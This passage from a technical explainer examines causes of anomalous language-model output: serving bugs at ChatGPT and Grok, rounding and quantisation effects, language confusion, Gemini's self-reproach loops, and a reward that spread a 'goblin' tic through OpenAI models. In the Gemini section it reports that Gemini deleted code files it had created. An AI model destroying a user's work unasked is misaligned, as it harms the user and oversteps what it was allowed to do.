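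OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) gives a different cause, a bug in an optimisation introduced on the day of the incident: "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a multiplication, on a graphics processor. According to its log, OpenAI identified the cause seven minutes after opening the investigation, and ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours later.

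OpenAI also wrote that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", just after describing numbers that map to tokens. This could mean that the software picked the wrong token identifiers or that it computed the wrong scores before choosing. The sentence about "clicklies" keeps English word order and endings, which would be surprising if the identifiers had merely shifted, because neighbouring entries in a vocabulary are usually unrelated. Distorted scores seem more likely, but OpenAI published no token records that could show which happened.

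Grok, the chatbot from xAI (now SpaceXAI), had a similar problem in August 2026. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) dates the first reports to 19 August and says they involved Grok Lite, with no similar reports from Grok accounts on X. A user who asked for a PDF got several paragraphs that opened "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another sent the single word "balls" and got "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". Refreshing the page didn't help some users. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, one person found that Grok's source links led to websites about reinforcement learning research.

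According to The American Bazaar, the company called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch", advised users to start a new chat, and pointed to a status page that listed no incidents. Gizmodo reports that the statement was a reply to a user from the official Grok account, and adds that a chatbot can't be expected to know why it is malfunctioning. So the statement is poor evidence of the cause. TechCrunch, which broke the story, could not reproduce the fault.

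*Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, lists the problem as resolved. The company has not published a detailed cause. Its September apology, covered in Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), was for a separate outage.

The garbled output started suddenly, in response to unrelated requests and in only one product, which suggests a serving fault. The samples also contain many of the most common English words, in no grammatical order. A model might write like this if its scores still reflected how common each word is but no longer depended on the preceding text. This is a guess from a few short samples, and a change of model or settings in Grok Lite could also explain the output.

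### Batch size and rounding

Most differences between one server and another are far smaller. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme case:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the small one vanishes in the rounding.

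Output can vary at temperature zero because the batch size changes with the number of people using the service, and this changes how the calculations are rounded. Many engineers blamed processors finishing their parallel work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this plays no part in ordinary text generation, where a GPU repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results.

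The lab asked an open Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". With kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds, even after the lab improved the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode added to SGLang, a program for serving open models.

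The number format also affects the output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one pair of runs, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on the first setup. On the second, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead and the answer continued differently. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model on a mathematics contest, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups was 9 percentage points under bf16 and zero under fp32.

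*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bf16 with fp16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of greedy answers differed, depending on the model and the task. In the model studied most closely, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems diverged. The median gap between the two highest logits where they diverged was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two logits were exactly tied. Where the answers agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

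These experiments explain why an answer changes, but Thinking Machines Lab and Yuan and colleagues show only switches between words that both fit. Du and colleagues' figures suggest why rounding rarely produces a word that doesn't fit. The typical disturbance of a logit in their figures is about 0.026. In the earlier example of a stray German word, the expected word's logit led by 8.9, more than 300 times that disturbance. Rounding also doesn't make an unlucky draw much more common. Raising a logit by 0.026 turns a chance of 1 in 10,000 into about 1.03 in 10,000.

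Rounding could still make a model output a foreign word if that word is already almost as likely as the expected one, as English words sometimes were in the Command R test. It can also cause a large error if other software relies on two rounded numbers being exactly equal, as happened with Claude. But there is no good evidence that ordinary differences in batch size or precision alone put stray characters into English text.

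### Quantisation

*Quantisation* stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. A weight that took 16 bits may take eight or four, so it can have only 256 or 16 different values within its group. The resulting errors are larger than ordinary rounding errors and are present for every request.

The available measurements concern answers in the wrong language and were made on 2024 models. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* reports that Cohere's Command R+ got worse at staying in the language of the prompt with 4-bit weights, but the 8-bit versions did not. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) found a smaller effect. A 103-billion-parameter Command model scored on average 0.1% higher with 4-bit weights than its 16-bit version. The largest drop in a single language was 2.1%, for German in a smaller model.

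When the same 103-billion-parameter model had to answer in a language other than that of the prompt, quantising both its weights and its intermediate results to eight bits lowered its average score by 1.2% and its score for Chinese by 2.3%. Quantisation can thus slightly affect which language a model answers in, but neither paper reports how often isolated foreign characters appear in English answers. With an open model, an investigator can measure this by running the same prompts through the quantised and original versions and counting the foreign characters in each set of answers.

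### Faults between tokens and text

Even when the model and the sampler have worked correctly, software can damage the text on its way to the reader. Chat services usually send an answer in small chunks while the model is writing it, so the first two bytes of 東 may arrive in one chunk and the last in the next. If the software converts each chunk to text separately, instead of holding the first two bytes until the last one arrives, the reader sees replacement symbols in place of the character.

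The investigator can recognize this fault because it affects Chinese, Japanese or Cyrillic text but never single-byte English letters. The damaged characters may flicker as the answer arrives, and may appear in different places when the user requests it again, because the chunks then end at different points. To check, the investigator joins all the bytes of the saved response and converts them to text in a single step. If the resulting text is undamaged, the fault is in the software that displayed the response.

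Software can also decode bytes with the wrong character encoding. The letter "é" is stored as the two bytes C3 A9 in UTF-8, and a program that expects an older one-byte encoding shows "Ã©". A mismatch between tokenizer and model is more serious. If an operator installs the wrong vocabulary file, the model outputs sensible token IDs but the software converts them to the wrong strings, producing fluent nonsense or word salad. Looking up the recorded token IDs in the correct vocabulary recovers the model's actual answer.

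Damaged text can also get back into the model's input, because many programs store a conversation as text and convert it back into tokens for the next turn. If converting the first answer to text added a replacement symbol, the model may copy that symbol into the second answer, this time generating it as a token. The investigator should therefore look for the first damaged turn.

### Signs of a serving fault, and a test on another platform

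A serving fault often begins on the day someone changes the hardware or software, and it usually has little to do with the topic of conversation. A problem caused by training appears with a new version of the model and may be more common on particular subjects. If several models start failing in the same week, as Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did, the cause is probably something they share.

A fault that appears on only one platform may also come from the serving system, but a platform includes more than its servers. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) summarises Anthropic's explanation for a month of complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic blamed three changes to the product rather than the servers that ran the model. The changes included a caching bug and a line in the operator's instructions that lowered evaluation scores by 3%.

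To compare two platforms fairly, the investigator should use the same model version, instructions and settings on both. Claude, for example, is available from Anthropic, Amazon and Google. The investigator should alternate between platforms, in case a provider repairs the fault during the test. Suppose that 12 of 300 answers on the first platform contain stray characters and none of 300 on the second do. If the true rate on both were 4%, 300 answers without stray characters would occur by chance about once in 200,000 attempts. If both platforms fail equally often, the model or the prompt is the more likely cause, although two platforms with the same chips and compiler could share a bug.

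For an open model, rescoring the saved tokens on a second machine, as described earlier, works best in fp32. Log-probability differences of a few hundredths are normal rounding, while a difference of several units points to a fault. The table applies to log-probabilities that the first server recorded after computing the scores but before sorting or truncating them.

| Cause | Odd token's probability on the first server | On the second machine | Recorded token identifiers |
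|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted scores | High | Low | Match the odd text |
| Most likely token lost in sorting | Usually low | Usually low | Match the odd text |
| Wrong conversion to text | High | High | Stand for the correct text |
| Unlucky draw | Low | Low | Match the odd text |
| Habit left by training | High | High | Match the odd text |

A lost token and an unlucky draw look alike here, but only the lost token can produce a low-ranked choice at temperature zero.

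For a closed model, nobody outside the company can see which chip handled a request, how many other requests shared the batch, what precision the servers used or when engineers last changed the software. Status pages can miss faults or report them late. Grok's listed no incident while users were posting examples of its word salad. Anthropic began its *Model output quality* (2025) log in September, although the faults it covers had started in August. Outsiders can compare platforms and record dates, but they depend on the provider to identify the faulty component, and the provider may say little. OpenAI gave a one-sentence technical explanation for ChatGPT's failure in 2024.

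## Checking the model's own preferences: changes of language and register

A fault that appears on every platform and persists at temperature zero without penalties or bans probably comes from the model's learned preferences or from the context. Many unexplained changes of language and register are faults of this kind. Researchers have measured changes of language in detail since 2024 but have done little work on changes of register.

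### One answer, scored three ways

*Language confusion* is output in a language the user neither used nor asked for. It can affect a word, a line or the whole answer, and its rate depends heavily on which of these a study counts. Suppose a user asks in English how to make tea and gets this answer:

1. Warm the pot with hot water.
2. Add one spoonful of чай per cup.
3. Подождите три минуты, прежде чем наливать.
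4. Serve it with milk or lemon.

The stray word in line 2 is Russian for "tea", and line 3 means "Wait three minutes before pouring." Studies usually identify the language of a word or token by its script, and the language of a line with a *language detector*, a program that guesses what language a text is in. The detector would label line 2 as English, because six of its seven words are English.

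| What the study counts | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7 | 25 | 28% |
| Tokens, if an English word takes one and a Russian word two | 14 | 32 | 44% |
| Lines | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Whole answer, judged by its main language | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Whole answer, if a single wrong word fails it | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In real results, too, the pass rate for words differs from the pass rate for whole answers. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. On average, 99.92% of words passed, but only 96.68% of answers had no wrong words. Those figures ignore English words, which often appear legitimately in technical text. When English words were also counted as errors, the share of answers without errors fell to 63.27%.

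Judging by script also fails when two languages share an alphabet. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had Llama 3 8B summarise French texts. A script check flagged only 0.24% of its tokens as wrong, but a language detector classified 47.14% of the lines as being in the wrong language.

### From whole answers in English to stray characters

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Cohere's researchers introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, with 7,100 prompts in 15 languages. An answer passes its main test only if every line is in the right language. These were the pass rates in 2024, in per cent:

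| Model | Prompt in the expected language | English prompt that requests another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+, August 2024 | 99.3 | 95.4 |

Llama 3 70B never passed in Korean because it kept answering in English. Its chat training probably caused this. The base version of Llama 2 70B passed 98.5% of the time in six languages including Arabic and Japanese, while the chat version passed 6.0%. Cohere's researchers then trained a base model on English-only examples of instructions and answers, which lowered its pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%. When they made 10% of the examples multilingual, the rate rose to 98.3%. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that multilingual training had a similar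 effect on the smaller Llama 3 8B.

The typical fault has since become smaller. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading commercial models on translating English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Korean and Thai. The human translations of these sentences contain no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output is an error. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one stray character.

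| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |

These are 2025 models, and the English source sentence in the context may have made Latin letters more likely. But even a rate of 0.5% would give a translation service 5,000 faulty answers per million requests.

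### When the wrong language is the first choice

Zhang and colleagues also examined the points where an answer can change language. They define a *confusion point* as a step where the tokens available for sampling include one in a different language from the previous token. They used the same translation task to provoke such points in Qwen3-8B and looked at how the tokens ranked.

At 56.74% of the confusion points, the wrong-language token ranked first, so greedy decoding would have chosen it. In a separate comparison, greedy decoding reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. A prompt that explained the fault and asked the model to avoid it produced the same reduction.

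Decoding noise therefore can't be the main explanation for this model, although it may decide the outcome at the other 43% of confusion points. In Command R, by contrast, most stray English words disappeared at temperature zero. The cause can differ between models, so an investigator has to check the ranks for each model.

Zhang and colleagues also found a token in the right language among Qwen3-8B's top three candidates 99.29% of the time. So the model nearly always ranked a suitable word near the top, but scored it slightly too low.

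They trace part of this bias to the length of the output vectors. Leaving aside the constant $b_i$, a token's logit is

$$z_i = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the token's vector and the context vector. The cosine measures how well the token fits the context, but a long vector raises the score regardless of fit. To take invented numbers, let $h$ have length 10. A Thai token of length 1.0 with a cosine of 0.50 scores 5.0. A Chinese token of length 1.3 with a cosine of 0.40 scores 5.2 and wins, although it fits less well.

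In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% of all vectors. For scripts with less training text, such as Thai and Hebrew, the figure is 0.14%. This difference can't explain mixtures of English and Chinese, because the vectors for both languages are long.

### A gate that blocks the wrong script

The Language Confusion Gate is a small network that takes the context vector as input before the model generates each token. It divides the vocabulary into four groups (Chinese and Japanese, Latin letters, symbols, and all other scripts) and predicts which groups the next token may come from. The software then removes candidate tokens from any other group before sampling.

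Zhang and colleagues trained the gate on about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages without changing the model. At each position they divided every logit by the length of the token's vector, which removes the bias, and took the tokens with the highest resulting scores. The gate learned to predict which groups those tokens belonged to.

Three rules limit the damage from a bad prediction. The gate never blocks symbols or the group of other scripts. It does nothing if none of the model's leading candidates belongs to a permitted group. And it always permits the script of the previous word, so a legitimate foreign phrase can continue. Because of this last rule, the gate has to catch a stray phrase at its first token.

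| Model | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese, before and after | Answers with stray Latin letters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% |

Translation quality stayed about the same. Qwen3-8B solved 84.36% of programming problems within ten attempts, down from 86.67%, while gpt-oss-20b improved slightly.

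The larger drawback is that the gate also removes some foreign words that belong in the text. Human judges picked out cases where Qwen3-8B had used English appropriately, and the gate would have allowed 86.7% of them. On sentences where Latin letters can be correct, human translators used them 38.36% of the time. Qwen3-8B used them 46.34% of the time without the gate and only 25.90% with it. The gate also can't distinguish Spanish from English, because it checks only the script.

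### A language feature that rises before the switch

Token ranks show that a model preferred the wrong language at a certain step, but not when the preference began. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the Qwen team, investigates this inside the model using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break up a model's internal numbers into a short list of *features*. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Chinese text".

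The team collected answers that had unexpectedly switched to Chinese and measured the strength of the Chinese feature at each token. In all five models they examined, the feature's average strength rose gradually over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the switch. An unlucky draw at the switch would not produce this rise, because the draw happens after the model has computed its scores and can't affect earlier tokens. Many of these switches must therefore have been building up while the text was still in the right language.

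The rise could still have been a side effect, for example of a topic that Chinese texts often discuss. To test this, the team went to the token just before the switch, subtracted the feature from the model's final layer, and let the answer continue:

$$x' = x - \lambda d$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal vector, $d$ is the direction of the Chinese feature, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to remove. The model switched to Chinese less often as $\lambda$ grew. Subtracting the feature of an unrelated language had almost no effect, so the Chinese feature helps cause the switch.

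The team also built the correction into training, with a penalty whenever a language feature exceeded its usual level in text of another language. These are the percentages of answers with an unexpected switch, after ordinary training and after training with the penalty:

| Model | To Chinese | To Russian | To Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.07 |

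The larger model still made about two thirds of its switches to Chinese. Some of its other abilities improved and others got worse. In a version with less training data, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 52.15% to 50.09%, while a coding score rose from 95.87% to 98.27%.

### Boosting the right tokens, or retraining them

Ukarapol and colleagues' Language-Aware Token Boosting needs no training or access to the model's internal features. It adds a constant $\alpha$ to the logit of every token in the wanted language, along with numbers and punctuation. This multiplies the odds of each boosted token against each unboosted one by $e^{\alpha}$, or about 20 for $\alpha = 3$, and leaves the odds between two boosted tokens unchanged.

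An adaptive version applies the boost only when the best wanted token and the best unwanted token have similar probabilities. The model can then still write a foreign name that is much more probable than any wanted token, but it can also still write an incorrect foreign word if its probability is just as far ahead.

Llama 3 8B gave 92.50% of its answers in the wrong language when prompted in Russian to summarise Russian texts. Explicitly asking for Russian cut this to 2.90%, and boosting cut it to 0.10%. The problem was harder to fix in Korean, where the rate fell from 99.63% to 27.27% with an explicit request and to 10.36% with boosting. The simple version of boosting did not slow the model down, but the adaptive version reduced its speed from about 1,146 tokens a second to 838. Because the method sorts tokens by script, it works less well between languages with the same alphabet.

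Choo and colleagues retrain the model instead, but only at the point where an answer first goes into the wrong language. Their program finds the first wrong-language token, takes the 16 most likely candidates at that position, and makes the wrong ones less likely. This raised the share of clean answers from 96.68% to 99.19%, while average accuracy on other tasks fell slightly, from 58.35% to 58.08%. Ordinary training on correct answers cleaned up the language almost as well but lowered accuracy to 50.71%. The targeted method lowered accuracy more when English counted as an error, from 58.24% to 56.17%.

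### Cues in the prompt

Before blaming training alone, the investigator should check the context for text in the language the model switched to. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) placed a Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions. In it, they told the model that the text was unrelated to the question and asked it to ignore the text. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote 58.2% of its answers wholly or partly in Hindi script.

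Four other models switched script in at most 1.2% of answers. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, has the same tokenizer as the model that switched often. All five models used greedy decoding, so neither the tokenizer nor random sampling can explain the difference. The Hindi sentence triggered the switch, but only in a model whose training had made it susceptible. Many of the switched answers were correct apart from the script, such as "Oregon" in Hindi letters. Of the 148 answers that were right without the Hindi sentence and changed script with it, 120 still named the right thing.

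When a user mixes languages, the model has to work out which one to answer in. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sentences that have the grammar of one language and some nouns from another, such as "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". Native speakers said they would expect an English reply to a sentence like this.

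The models answered in Korean more than 99% of the time when the grammar was Korean, but they also often answered in Korean when it was English. The table shows how often they correctly chose English, first with the question alone and then with a written rule to follow the language of the grammar.

| Model | Question alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% |
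| Exaone 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% |

All five models almost always used the right language when the prompt named it, so they could write English but had guessed wrong about which language the user wanted. Their guesses followed superficial cues. A larger share of Korean letters made a Korean answer more likely, as did a Korean word at the end of the question, whatever its role in the sentence. The language of the first word made no difference. An investigator can test for this by rewording the question so that it ends in the expected language.

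OLA also shows that training after the base stage can add stray characters. Oh and colleagues counted how many answers to the Korean-grammar questions contained letters from an unrelated script, mostly Russian or Japanese. The rate was 0.24% for the base OLMo, 1.88% after training on example answers, and 7.77% after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Qwen2.5's rate rose from 0.24% to 2.00%, and the related reasoning model QwQ reached 9.42%. If training also made the answers longer, the extra length would account for part of the increase.

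Some of these intrusions form invented words. In a Korean answer, OLMo wrote "colonialism" as "колон리ализ", with a Korean syllable between two Russian fragments. It is pronounced roughly "kolon-ri-aliz", which preserves the sound of the word, so a reader who knows both scripts can recover the meaning.

### When a switch is right

People who speak several languages often switch between them, and some of a model's switches are equally sensible. An answer about a French poem has to quote French. Korean or Arabic text about computing will contain "Python", and an English explanation of a Chinese idiom needs the Chinese characters. A detector that counts all of these as errors will overestimate how often the model switches languages by mistake.

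A practical test is whether a competent writer of the language would have used the same word. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a Korean sentence about police entering a prison yard contains the English word "yard". Korean has an ordinary word for it, 마당, so the English adds nothing.

When users mix languages, the language they want for the answer often depends on the task. Someone who pastes an English draft and asks in Korean for corrections wants English back, but probably wants a summary of the same draft in Korean. Users rarely say which language they want. In 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, Oh and colleagues found only 45 in which the user named the language of the answer. For over 92% of the mixed questions, their judges said that an answer in the wrong language would make them specify the language next time or reject the answer. Language switches in a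 model's private reasoning text are a separate matter, since they may affect how well it solves problems.

### Changes of register are harder to measure

A slip from formal prose into slang may contain no foreign characters, and no standard program detects it the way a language detector finds Russian. The Language Confusion Benchmark left styles and registers to future work.

The closest studies mostly measure something broader. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) grades whether an answer keeps to a requested style. An answer that begins in that style and later reverts counts as a partial match. A single sentence in the wrong register doesn't lower the grade, so this scale would miss half a sentence of slang in a business letter.

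*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) finds that even the first and second parts of a human-written text can differ in style by a statistically significant amount. A measured shift in a model's answer therefore means little without human texts of the same kind for comparison. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models answer neutral prompts in a fairly formal register, close to that of news and school contexts. If a casual answer suddenly turns formal, the model may have returned to this default.

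### Gemini's self-reproach

The best-documented change of register is in Google's Gemini. Users reported that it repeatedly made self-loathing statements, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates these reports to between June and early August 2025. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* describes a screenshot from June in which Gemini wrote "I am a fool", said nobody could trust it any more, and deleted the code files it had created. In another session, according to PC Gamer, Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug, called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and all possible universes, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

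Logan Kilpatrick of Google called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already released partial fixes, according to Windows Central.

A loop can explain the 86 repetitions, because each copy of a sentence in the context makes another copy more likely. *Qwen-Scope* identifies features in Qwen3-8B whose activation rises sharply when endless repetition begins. Amplifying these features makes normal answers repeat themselves, and suppressing them reduces the repetition. They are also active when a user asks the model to repeat something, so they respond to repetition in general. They don't explain why Gemini's loop consisted of self-reproach rather than a line of code.

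In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions, some of them impossible, and rejected every answer with replies such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, and a second rater largely agreed with its scores.

Only Google's models, Gemini and the open Gemma, regularly produced strong expressions of distress. After eight rounds, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's conversations scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models from other developers. Its average score rose from 1.5 in the first round to 5.5 in the eighth. In the most extreme cases, its grammar broke down, as in "I AM FORGET NEVER. what am trying do doing!" Gemini 2.5 Flash also berated itself, but in coherent sentences.

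### Separating the causes of a register shift

At least four causes could contribute to an outburst like this. The training text includes angry and despairing writing, so a model can produce that register. The context may make an outburst more likely. The training that gives a chat model its persona, meaning its usual character and tone, may make outbursts more or less likely. Finally, a loop may keep an outburst going.

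Soligo and colleagues separated the first three to some extent. They cut off 20 of Gemma's frustrated responses at set points and paraphrased them to remove Gemma's style. The base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen2.5 and OLMo then each wrote 50 continuations of every fragment. The base models behaved similarly, and all sometimes expressed frustration, which suggests that the training text is a shared source. The chat versions diverged. When the fragment ended after 20 tokens, before any emotional language, Gemma's chat version expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, its base version in 2%, and the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo in none.

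Context also affected the scores, which rose with each rejection. Reassuring words in the prompt lowered Gemma's average on three-round puzzles from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its responses still scored 5 or higher.

Soligo and colleagues reduced Gemma's frustration by training it on only 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, teaching it to prefer the calm response in each pair to the frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. It also fell on other kinds of questions, and the model did no worse on mathematics and reasoning tests. The researchers would still prefer developers to prevent the problem earlier in training, because training a more capable model not to express frustration might leave the cause in place.

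This is strong evidence about Gemma, but it supports only an inference about Gemini, because outsiders can't test Gemini's base version. It also covers only one register, emotional distress, under sustained pressure. The evidence for other shifts, such as slang in a formal letter or Claude Opus 5's notes to itself after nearly empty messages, is mostly single examples, with no published rates like those for stray Chinese characters.

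With an open model, an investigator can apply the same method to any change of register. The investigator cuts the saved text just before the first odd phrase and generates 50 new continuations from it. They then generate a second set from the same text without the suspected cue, such as an angry message or a pasted forum post, and a third set with the base version of the model. If the odd register appears only in the first set, the cue triggered it. If it persists without the cue but is rare in the base model, the later training is the more likely cause.

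## Tracing recurring odd words to training

The training that turns a base model into a chat model has many parts, and a developer who wants to remove an odd word has to find which part caused it. Developers usually suspect *reinforcement learning*, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely.

### How a useless word can earn a reward

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Let $A$ be an attempt's score minus the average. For every token in that attempt, training pushes the logits by an amount proportional to

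$$A\,(y_i - p_i),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that the model wrote and 0 for all others. This is the update from ordinary training multiplied by $A$, and $A$ is the same for the whole attempt.

Suppose that four of eight attempts at a mathematics problem succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success then has an $A$ of +0.5. If one success contains a pointless "overshadow" and no other attempt uses the word, it gets the same +0.5 as the steps that solved the problem, and almost nothing offsets the resulting increase in its probability.

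Luck of this kind rarely carries a word far, because a word with no bearing on success also turns up in failed attempts, which push it back down. Let $p$ be the chance of the word at a given point and $\delta$ the difference in average score between attempts with and without it. The average push on its logit is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\delta .$$

With $\delta = 0$, the pushes cancel on average, and the word can spread only through a run of lucky successes. A small positive $\delta$ spreads the word steadily, and faster as it becomes more common. The push is about 90 times as strong at $p = 0.1$ as at $p = 0.001$, so a word may go unnoticed for a long time and then seem to appear suddenly. $\delta$ can be positive even if the word itself doesn't help. The scorer may reward its tone, or the word may occur mainly in long attempts that succeed more often for other reasons.

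The same thing can happen in reasoning text that the scorer never sees. The forum post *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT* points out that the reward may depend only on the final answer, while the update applies to the whole sequence, including the reasoning. The post presents this as a hypothesis and asks others to test it.

Meta observed something similar while training a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code. *CWM* (2025) reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later when some attempts succeed despite containing it. This happened especially in software engineering tasks that the model carried out as an agent. Such tasks can take thousands of tokens, which probably leaves plenty of room for gibberish alongside the steps that matter. Meta released a version of the model from the end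 of each of three training stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning, so outsiders can count the gibberish at each stage.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most complete public account of such a search. OpenAI's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. "Goblin" is an ordinary word and nothing was wrong with its tokens, so the case is useful mainly for its method, which would work just as well on an invented word.

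In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI started counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked the team to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit seemed to have grown since the launch, but the cause was still unclear. A popular game, for example, could have had the same effect by making users talk about goblins.

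The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

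times as many goblins as in the rest of ChatGPT. A fashion among users would have spread more evenly.

The Nerdy instructions alone could have caused this concentration, since a playful style makes mentions of goblins more likely. To check whether training contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher than those without.

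Comparing outputs for the same task was important because a request for a fairy tale might both invite goblins and be easy to score well on. But the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how strong the preference was, although even a weak preference can be enough to make the word recur. Outputs with goblins may also be more playful throughout, and may have scored higher for that reason rather than for the word itself. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word in otherwise identical outputs and scoring both versions could separate the two effects.

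The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the word "goblin" also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked the word through training with and without the instructions and found that its use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if it went from 10 to 40 uses per 10,000 outputs with the instructions, it would have gone from about 1 to 4 without them. The same weights produce both kinds of output, so a change to the weights that makes a word more likely in one context can easily make it more likely in another.

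Reusing model outputs as training data then made the habit harder to remove. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers, some of which come from earlier models. An answer that mentions goblins and earns a reward in one round of training can therefore become an example in the next. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so deleting every example that mentioned a creature would have removed good data too.

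OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers were excluded. The habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions.

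Employees noticed the goblins in Codex at once, and OpenAI added a line to the model's instructions to suppress them. This doesn't fix the underlying cause, and OpenAI published a command that removes the line for users who like goblins. OpenAI's account doesn't include results from a model trained entirely after the repairs, which would be the best test of its diagnosis.

### Where o3's vocabulary came from

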